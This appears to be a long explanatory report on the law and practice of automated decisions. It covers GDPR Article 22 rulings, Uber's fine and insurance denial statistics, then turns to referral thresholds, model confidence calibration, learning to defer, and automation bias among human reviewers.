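In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU (2025) held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must show her which of her data the company used and how, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026). In its own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU says the purpose is to let her understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would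 not achieve that, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that after the judgment, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

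For the €8,000 loan, a useful explanation could be short: "We recorded your yearly income as €3,000. Our minimum is €15,000." The applicant would see the mistake at once. "Your application did not meet our criteria" would not help her find it, and a 40-page description of the document-reading software would be almost as useless.

A score takes more work to explain. Suppose another applicant's estimated default risk is 12% and the lender's cut-off is 10%. In the logistic formula that lenders commonly use, risk depends on the weighted sum

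$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about −1.99 at a risk of 12% and −2.20 at 10%. If each €1,000 of existing debt adds 0.1 to the sum, he would have needed about €2,100 less debt to get the loan. He can use that figure to plan, or to object that he repaid one of the debts last month. The lender should give only examples that make sense for the applicant. It would be true but pointless to tell him that he would have qualified if he were ten years older.

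### Uber's €825 million fine

The largest fine in an Article 22 case followed complaints about Uber from 171 French drivers. They went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020. As CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains, the Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. It fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026.

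From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and their ratings from passengers. It temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected signs of possible fraud, such as apparent detours to inflate fares. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block. According to the Dutch authority, the software permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

The Dutch regulator found that no person took part in Uber's decisions to block drivers, and that these decisions significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver can't earn anything through Uber. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how the decisions worked. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the regulator didn't divide the fine between the two breaches and that, by its account, Uber has since stopped the practice.

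Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

The dispute over permanent removals matters legally because Article 22 doesn't cover decisions that an employee really makes. In 2023, in a case brought by other drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivations for fraud. That ruling concerned fraud, not ratings, so it doesn't settle the question. Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, the authority's finding on temporary blocks could stand. Uber would then have to argue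 that losing a few days' income doesn't significantly affect a driver, which would be difficult to show for a driver with rent to pay.

The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion, not on the drivers' losses. The fine is 1.85% of that turnover, a little under half the legal maximum of 4%. Dividing it by 126 drivers gives a misleading figure of about €6.5 million each, because the 126 covers only one year out of about five and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published a total.

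Uber has appealed, and the outcome is uncertain. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies. None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

### Rules in force and rules to come

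A deployer that works in several countries faces different rules, and some of the dates have moved.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | Main protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Prohibition with exceptions and safeguards | In force, with a change under debate |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses of AI, such as credit scoring and hiring | Oversight by a person able to override the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
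| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Information, human review and a way to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces a human decision on matters such as work or housing | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Systems that materially influence important decisions | Reasons, correction of data and human review | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

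In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have let a decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would have removed the main weakness in the lender's argument.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that their May 2026 draft restored the "right not to be subject" wording. The draft kept the clarification about contracts only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but doesn't bind them. He regrets this because he thinks regulators will continue to read the exception narrowly. The digital rights group EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, welcomed an earlier draft for dropping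 what it saw as a weakening of Article 22.

The exception is nearly useless if "necessary" means that no person could have made the decision, but it covers almost every lender if "necessary" means only that automation is convenient. The applicant would keep her right to human review under either reading, so the change would matter most to deployers deciding whether they may automate at all. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament start only once Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

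The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These people must be able to understand the system's output and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so a lender still has to check Article 22 of the GDPR separately. The Act also covers only AI, which generally excludes fixed rules written by people, such as "refuse anyone who earns less than €15,000". Article 22 applies in full to such rules. The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them by 16 months, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

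Britain now lets firms make significant automated decisions without fitting them into one of the EU's three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data. A firm can rely on its "legitimate interests", but must still tell people about the decisions and offer a way to contest them that includes human review. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) warns that Uber's process wouldn't automatically have been legal under these rules either. The refused loan applicant has much the same remedy under both systems, but an EU lender has to justify the automation before it starts.

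California's rules let people opt out of some automated decisions, but a business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many bank loans fall outside the rules. Borrowers who are refused a loan in the US rely mainly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles them to the specific reasons, generally within 30 days. The Act gives them no right to a human decision, and it lets the lender write "insufficient income" without stating the income it recorded, so the applicant with the misread payslip might never discover the mistake.

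Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a much narrower law on automated decisions. People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review, but the deployer has to provide the review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. That limit could exclude the cheapest, highest-volume decisions, where a customer is least likely to have already dealt with a person.

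### Health insurance denials

Some US states go further and let only clinicians refuse requests for medical care. Since January 2025, California has let health insurers use AI to assess these requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Texas restricted automated refusals in September 2025, and a similar law in Arizona took effect in July 2026.

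These laws have two large gaps. They don't cover health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating such plans. They also deal with medical necessity, which is only one reason for refusing to pay. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that a lack of medical necessity accounted for about 6% of in-network denials by insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov in 2023. Missing paperwork and services outside the policy were more common reasons.

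Patients in the US can also appeal health insurers' denials. KFF analysed 2024 data on Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own. The plans decided nearly 53 million requests for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment, and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

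On HealthCare.gov, insurers denied 19% of in-network claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and 44% of the appeals succeeded. The success rate may be lower because the reasons for denial are different. A doctor's letter can show that a scan is necessary, but it can't make a policy cover a scan that it excludes.

Neither set of figures separates denials by software from denials by people, so they show how well appeals work as a safeguard but not whether automation makes more mistakes. Appeals work rather well for people who use them. But the Medicare Advantage insurers reversed only about 9% of all their denials (11.5% × 80.7%), and nearly all the rest were never appealed.

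A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) write in *Challenging the Machine* that appeals can involve confusing paperwork and time away from work, and that many people can't afford a lawyer. These obstacles are greatest for people on low incomes, who also have the most to lose from a wrongly refused benefit.

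### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

The Medicare Advantage patients who appealed probably aren't typical of everyone who received a denial, because a patient whose doctor is sure that the insurer has made a mistake has more reason to appeal. The 81% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of all denials that are wrong.

Suppose for simplicity that appeals always reach the right answer. Let $s$ be the share of appeals that succeed and $w$ the share of all denials that are wrong. If a wrongly denied patient is $k$ times as likely to appeal as a correctly denied one, then

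$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k \times \frac{w}{1-w}$$

With $s$ at 80.7%, the left side is about 4.2. If wrongly and correctly denied patients are equally likely to appeal ($k = 1$), 81% of denials are wrong. If wrongly denied patients are 4 times as likely to appeal, the error rate is about 51%, and if they are 20 times as likely, it is about 17%. The appeal figures alone can't determine the error rate, which could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

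In a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs mistakenly treated the reversal rate on appeal as the overall error rate of nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They alleged an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, while also stating that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The model may still have been very inaccurate, but its error rate among the other 99.8% could be quite different.

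Reversals aren't a perfect measure of mistakes either. An insurer may reverse a denial that was reasonable at the time because a doctor sent new records on appeal, or it may pay a small claim to end a dispute. A reviewer may also uphold a wrong denial by applying the same faulty rule that led to it.

Michigan's fraud findings allow a rough check on using appeals to estimate error rates. Appeal results suggested that 92% of the findings were wrong, but a later review of unchallenged findings reversed about 70% of them. The appeal figure was too high, but it correctly indicated a serious problem.

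To learn the actual error rate, a deployer has to examine cases that nobody appealed. Suppose an insurer has clinicians decide a random sample of 400 such denials afresh, and they find that 60 were wrong. That is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the other figures match those for Medicare Advantage, the overall error rate is

$$0.115 \times 0.807 + 0.885 \times 0.15 \approx 23\%$$

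This is far below 81%, but it would still mean more than 900,000 wrong denials out of 4.1 million, nearly 60% of them in cases that nobody appealed.

### Correcting the cases nobody appealed

Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor both the number and the nature of challenges, since these can reveal errors that affect many people. An organisation misses most of this information if it treats each successful appeal as a correction to one case, as Australia's welfare department did under Robodebt.

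The first task is to record why each appeal succeeded. Suppose 40 appeals about scans succeed in a month, and in 36 of them the software had treated a follow-up scan after cancer as routine screening, which the policy doesn't cover. One such mistake could be an isolated error, but 36 suggest a fault in the rule the software uses to classify scans.

The insurer should then stop the rule from denying anyone else and search its records for every denial the rule produced. If these patients appealed at the average rate of 11.5%, the 36 successful appeals would represent about 313 wrong denials, 277 of which nobody appealed. The true number may be lower, because wrongly denied patients probably appeal more often, and the search will show what it is. The search depends on the insurer having a record of each decision. Landau and colleagues consider it crucial that a system can also reproduce a past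 decision from the same inputs. An AI agent may be unable to do this, which makes the original record even more important.

For some errors, the organisation can correct all the cases at once. If the misclassified scan was the only reason for refusal, the insurer can approve all 277 requests, or pay for the scans patients have already had, without asking anyone to apply. If the outcome also depends on facts the insurer doesn't have, it should contact the patients and ask a specific question, such as whether the scan followed cancer treatment. If its own records are enough to correct a denial, it should do so even if the patient doesn't reply.

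Deadlines can prevent this kind of correction. A patient who had 60 days to appeal may learn about the faulty rule a year later, when someone else wins an appeal. The deployer can avoid this by committing in advance to reopen every case affected by a confirmed systematic error, even if the deadline has passed. It should also tell those affected what went wrong, because some may have paid for the scan themselves or gone without it.

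## Choosing which cases go to a person

Appeals bring a case to a person only if somebody objects, and most people don't. A deployer can also send cases to a reviewer before the outcome takes effect. Reviewing every case would cancel most of the savings from automation, so the deployer has to choose which ones to send.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the automated outcome is wrong (in the lending formulas, $p$ is the risk of default). Let $c$ be the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong outcome, $f$ the chance that she changes a right outcome to a wrong one, $L$ the loss from a wrong outcome and $k$ the cost of the review.

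Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With a review, a wrong outcome survives with probability $1-c$, a right one becomes wrong with probability $f$, and the deployer pays $k$. The review is worthwhile if

$$pL > p(1-c)L + (1-p)fL + k$$

which simplifies to

$$p\,c\,L - (1-p)\,f\,L > k$$

The left side is what the reviewer saves by correcting errors, minus what she costs by adding new ones. Solving for $p$ gives a threshold for referral:

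$$p > \frac{k/L + f}{c + f}$$

Suppose a wrong outcome costs €400 and a review costs €8, and the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outcomes and spoils 2% of right ones. The deployer should refer cases with more than about a 6.5% chance of error. If the reviewer corrects only 20% of wrong outcomes, the threshold rises to about 18%. Weaker reviewers therefore justify fewer referrals, and a deployer that finds its reviewers missing errors should improve $c$, the share of wrong outcomes they correct, before sending them more cases. That share depends heavily on how the deployer organises the review.

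Even a free review can do harm. When $k$ is zero, the threshold for the better reviewer is still 3.2%, because below that level she introduces more errors than she corrects.

The loss $L$ should include what the customer loses. If the deployer bears only €100 of the €400 and ignores the rest, its threshold becomes 16% and it leaves many errors unreviewed at its customers' expense.

Reviewers are also better at some cases than others. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that choosing what to automate depends on estimating both the machine's and the human's error for each case. In the American car-loan experiment, for example, referring the complex loans would probably have been a mistake despite their high $p$, because underwriters did especially badly on them.

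### Estimating the chance of an error

Many systems attach a confidence to each output. Subtracting it from 100% gives $p$ only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time.

Language models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them now old, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, given only the person's sex and an age already reached, they stated 34.2% confidence, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. This is awkward for a deployer that uses stated confidence to choose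 cases for human review, because the hard cases are the ones it most needs to identify.

Models may overstate their confidence partly because of how they produce the number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of this overconfidence to a small group of internal components that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. The later stages of training may strengthen this tendency.

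The software's stated confidence can still be useful for ranking cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, but recommends using it as a ranking signal and recalibrating it before reading it as a probability. To recalibrate it, the deployer takes past cases where it has established the right outcome, groups them by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group. If the software was wrong in 40 of the 500 cases where it stated at least 95% confidence, $p$ for that group is 8%. This is above the 6.5% threshold, so all cases with that level of stated confidence should go to a reviewer.

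The deployer only needs to know whether a case's chance of error is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about a similar rule. For example, a case with a 0.5% chance of error and one with a 4% chance both stay with the software.

The accuracy of a model's high-probability answers needs to be estimated separately for each task. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each. One of them, JEV, correctly identified what a customer wanted in 78.7% of cases, and in 97.1% of those where its probability was at least 0.9. But when another model, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, classified how calls had ended, only 75% of its answers with a probability that high were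 correct.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026), four language models were underconfident when they recommended films and overconfident when they recommended toys. A shop that calibrated its agent on one type of product would have the wrong threshold for sending cases to a person when the agent handled another.

### The reject option and learning to defer

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with a reject option, meaning that it may decline to classify an input. If declining costs a fraction $d$ of what an error costs, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above $1-d$. For example, if sending a case to a person costs €8 and an error costs €400, $d$ is 2%, so the chance of being right must be above 98%.

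Chow's rule is the referral rule with a perfect reviewer, who corrects every error ($c = 1$) and spoils no right outcomes ($f = 0$). With the reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of right outcomes, the confidence threshold below which cases are referred falls to about 93.5%. Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that it isn't appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. A deployer with such scores does better to test several thresholds on cases whose correct outcomes are known and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

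The reject option depends only on how uncertain the machine is. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Predict Responsibly*, also takes into account how well the person would do. The training data contain the facts of each past case, the right outcome and the decision a person made. In a typical version, training adds a penalty of $L$ when the system decides a case wrongly, $k$ when it refers a case that the person gets right, and $k + L$ when it refers one that the person gets wrong. The system learns to keep cases where people do badly and refer those where they do well. It can also specialise in the cases it keeps, because its own predictions on referred cases don't affect the penalty.

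Suppose the software has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two applications. The first is complicated, and reviewers have been wrong about 40% of applications like it. The second has an unusual document, and reviewers have been wrong about 5% of such applications. The reject option would treat the two alike, while learning to defer would leave the first to the software and send the second to a reviewer.

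Few organisations have the data for this, since they would need both people's decisions and the right outcomes for the same cases. A simpler version leaves the existing software unchanged and trains only the rule for when to defer. This may work nearly as well. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared language models trained to abstain with methods that add the decision to abstain afterwards, and found that the apparent advantage of training came largely from better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain.

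A reviewer's reliability also changes over time. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), fatigue and bias cause large shifts, but most earlier methods assume that reliability stays constant. The paper proposes a system that uses each reviewer's recent results to predict how reliable she will be on the next case. This could matter for reviewers like the Chinese loan officers whose decisions got worse late on Fridays, though an employer might find it easier to shorten the Friday shift.

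### Letting the agent decide when to ask

The deployer of an AI agent can tell the model to refer a case to a person when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make this choice. The models predicted, for example, whether a lender had approved an application or whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They also received a hint about how accurate such a prediction was likely to be. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate it to a person.

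The accuracy at which a model escalated half of its cases ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two others, which would have escalated most cases even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted this threshold. Two deployers who gave different models the same instruction could therefore create very different workloads for their reviewers.

Telling models how much worse an error was than an escalation helped only some of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, so the right policy was to act if accuracy was at least 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, barely improved until it had both this information and more time to reason, which raised its share from 62.0% to 78.8%.

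Further training on worked examples raised Qwen's score to nearly 100%. Without the hint about accuracy, however, the model produced an unfounded figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic but not its own error rate. Since ordinary software can do the arithmetic perfectly, it seems better to keep the rule outside the model and use the model's recalibrated confidence as one of the inputs.

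The quality of a system's stated confidence can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It used half the cases to set a confidence cut-off for each system, below which a case would go to a person, and the other half to test that cut-off. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with review, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet only 29.6%, because Sonnet's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

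Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as these two but gave only five different confidence values. The only cut-off that met the researchers' requirements meant sending every case to a person, so the confidence values saved no work.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right, but no clinicians reviewed those cases in this study. Under that assumption, even full review could not have raised accuracy above 90%. Some of the systems that passed would have failed with less accurate reviewers.

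Their test on fresh cases is worth copying. When setting the cut-offs, they added a safety margin of five percentage points to the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the cut-offs set with the margin passed the test on fresh cases. Without the margin, only 46% passed, because a cut-off often does well by chance on the cases used to choose it.

### Simpler ways to choose

Many deployers refer cases without estimating $p$. Often, software can approve applications but only people can refuse them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses this arrangement for some visa and residence applications. As IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains, a tool confirms that routine applicants meet the eligibility rules and sends everyone else to an officer. It never refuses anyone or recommends refusal. For visitor records, an officer still does the security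 checks and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the department could assess the eligibility of simple visa applications 87% faster this way.

US state laws that let only clinicians refuse medical care follow much the same pattern. Arizona's law requires a medical director to review medical-necessity denials individually and use independent judgment, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Washington has had a similar law since June 2026.

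Having a person review only refusals protects people from wrong automatic refusals, but it lets wrong approvals through, and people who get something by mistake rarely complain. It suits decisions where a wrong approval does little harm or is easy to reverse. A lender that can't get its money back has more reason to review approvals too.

Sending only some cases to a person can shift the harm from refusal to delay. Canada's auditor general told a parliamentary committee that applicants who passed the automated check got faster decisions while others continued to wait a long time (House of Commons of Canada, 2023). The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found in its *Reports of the Auditor General of Canada to the Parliament of Canada* (2023) that the department had neither monitored these differences nor moved staff to keep waiting times roughly equal.

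IRCC replied in *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) that the tool puts no application on hold and that the remaining cases often need more work, for example because they involve children or unfamiliar foreign documents. That explains part of the gap, but not why nobody had measured it. The sorting may also influence officers, although IRCC says that sending an application to manual review doesn't suggest anything is wrong with it. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a study arguing that the sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal.

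Another simple method is to always require human review before a large or irreversible outcome, such as taking money from someone's wages or closing an account. This requires no estimate of $p$, and it still works when the model is confidently wrong. But it misses small errors, however many there are. The Australian government recovered an average of about $2,000 from each person who repaid a Robodebt debt, so a $10,000 threshold could have sent at most a fifth of their cases to a person.

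A fixed stop also needs a more careful review than usual. At a 2% chance of error, the reviewer in the €400 example would correct 1.2% of all outcomes but spoil almost 2%, so the review would do more harm than good however large $L$ is. If an hour-long review cost €48, corrected 90% of errors and spoiled only one in 1,000 right outcomes, it would be worthwhile for losses above about €2,800.

Deployers can also send a person any inputs unlike those the system has handled before, but they can't rely on the system's confidence to find these. When customers' requests matched none of the available categories, eight of the nine decision models that Laskar and colleagues tested recognised this only 6% to 27% of the time. Of the 14 wrong answers to which JEV gave a probability of at least 0.9, 12 were on requests of this kind. The ninth model, Gemini-Decision-1, recognised 86.8% of such requests,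 so a deployer can avoid much of the problem by including them in its tests before choosing a model.

Referring unfamiliar inputs to a person won't catch a familiar-looking case that contains a wrong fact. A payslip for €3,000 is ordinary, so it didn't trigger a referral when the software recorded the amount as a yearly income. The car-loan applicants of 2020 also looked much like earlier ones, although the economy had changed.

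Of these methods, only referral on request uses the customer's own knowledge of her case. But like appeals, it misses customers who don't notice the mistake or don't ask for a review, and every error in the customer's favour.

### Why some cases should be chosen at random

All these methods leave some cases that nobody examines, and the deployer can't tell from the referred cases how many of the unexamined ones contain errors. A mistaken estimate of their reliability can also last indefinitely. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns how reliable its confidence is while it operates. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it refers the case to an expert. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may start accepting all answers at that level, and then it never receives the evidence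 that would correct the mistake.

They solve this by assuming the worst about any confidence level with few checked answers, so the system keeps referring those cases to a person until it has more evidence. Reviewing a random sample of the cases the software handles alone is a simpler precaution, and it also catches faults that appear later.

The sample has to be fairly large. If a fault affects a share $q$ of outcomes, the chance of finding at least one example among $n$ random cases is

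$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A random sample of about 600 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that affects 0.5% of outcomes. A smaller sample with no errors can be falsely reassuring. If 1% of all outcomes were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 wrong outcomes a day for a deployer with 10,000 daily cases.

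These figures hold only if the person checking the sample recognises the fault every time it appears. If she notices it only 60% of the time, she needs to check about 1,000 cases instead of 600.

It makes sense to sample heavily after a launch or a change to the model, and lightly once the results have been stable for a while. A deployer that checks 20 random cases a day needs 30 working days to reach 600, by which time a fault at this rate would have affected 1,500 people. If it checks 600 on the first day, about 50 people are affected.

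A plain random sample also provides little information about small groups. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, a sample of 600 will contain about 12 of them. A deployer that suspects a problem with their applications should draw a separate sample from that group.

### How many reviewers

The referral rule treats the cost of a review, $k$, as fixed, but it rises when reviewers are busy. Suppose a deployer handles 10,000 cases a day and refers 6% of them. At ten minutes each, these 600 reviews take 100 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the deployer needs 17 reviewers at work every day and has to employ about 20 to cover holidays and illness.

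Those 17 people can review 612 cases a day, only 12 more than the 600 they receive. If referrals double to 1,200, they can either spend about five minutes on each case or keep to ten minutes and let the backlog grow by 588 cases a day. After five working days, the backlog would be nearly 3,000 cases, almost another week's work.

Referrals are most likely to surge when conditions change and the software makes more mistakes. Trained reviewers are hard to find at such times, as the car lenders discovered in 2020. If managers respond by halving the time per case, $c$ will probably fall, but the files will still show that a person reviewed everything.

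It is more honest to raise the threshold. In the model that Saketos and colleagues analyse, the best policy compares the expected cost of an error with the full cost of a referral, including the delay it causes for later cases. The threshold for referral therefore depends on the length of the queue. If delays add €12 to the €8 cost of a review, the threshold in the €400 example rises from 6.5% to about 11%. Cases between the two figures then go ahead without review, but the deployer knows which ones they are and can check them later. (Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so their model leaves out the errors that a rushed reviewer makes.)

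When more cases are above the threshold than reviewers can handle, the deployer also has to rank them. One option is to rank them by $p$. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the chance of an error by how correctable it is and how much harm it does, then dividing by the cost of the review. They compared the two rankings on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. With either ranking, nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong. About 43 of those selected by $p$ were errors that could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with about 102 under the proposed ranking.

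This test used fixed rules instead of human reviewers to decide which errors were correctable, so the size of the gain may differ with real reviewers. The new ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to correct. It selected none of the answers that overgeneralized a finding. A deployer that ranks cases this way should therefore keep its fixed stops for the most harmful outcomes. If reviewers can't correct such errors even with enough time, referral won't help, and the deployer should reconsider whether software ought to propose those outcomes at all.

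## Making human review catch errors

Sending the right cases to a human reviewer achieves little if the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes. The best-known allegation of such nominal review is against Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks the test or treatment on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna can pay matching claims automatically. The others go to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. In March 2023 ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

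Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx exists to speed up payment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

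The records also show that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, which is hard to reconcile with careful review, whatever the true average was.

More time might not have helped much. Even by Cigna's account, the doctor checked a diagnosis code against the same coverage policy that the software had applied, so she would nearly always get the same answer. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that showed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor then reviewed the medical record afresh and found the test necessary,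 and Cigna paid. The company had expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of an algorithm called PxDx to deny claims. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd refused to read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three patients from the case whose claims, Cigna said, had never gone through PxDx. Patients often can't tell whether software handled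 their claim, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common obstacle in such lawsuits.

At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible, so no court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims properly. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides had proposed to exchange arguments on this request until March 2027, and that the court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

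### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine didn't flag. It affects experts too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

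Better software can make human reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those with weaker AI. He attributes this to incentives, since a person who expects the AI to be right gains little by checking it. An employer that upgrades its software therefore can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

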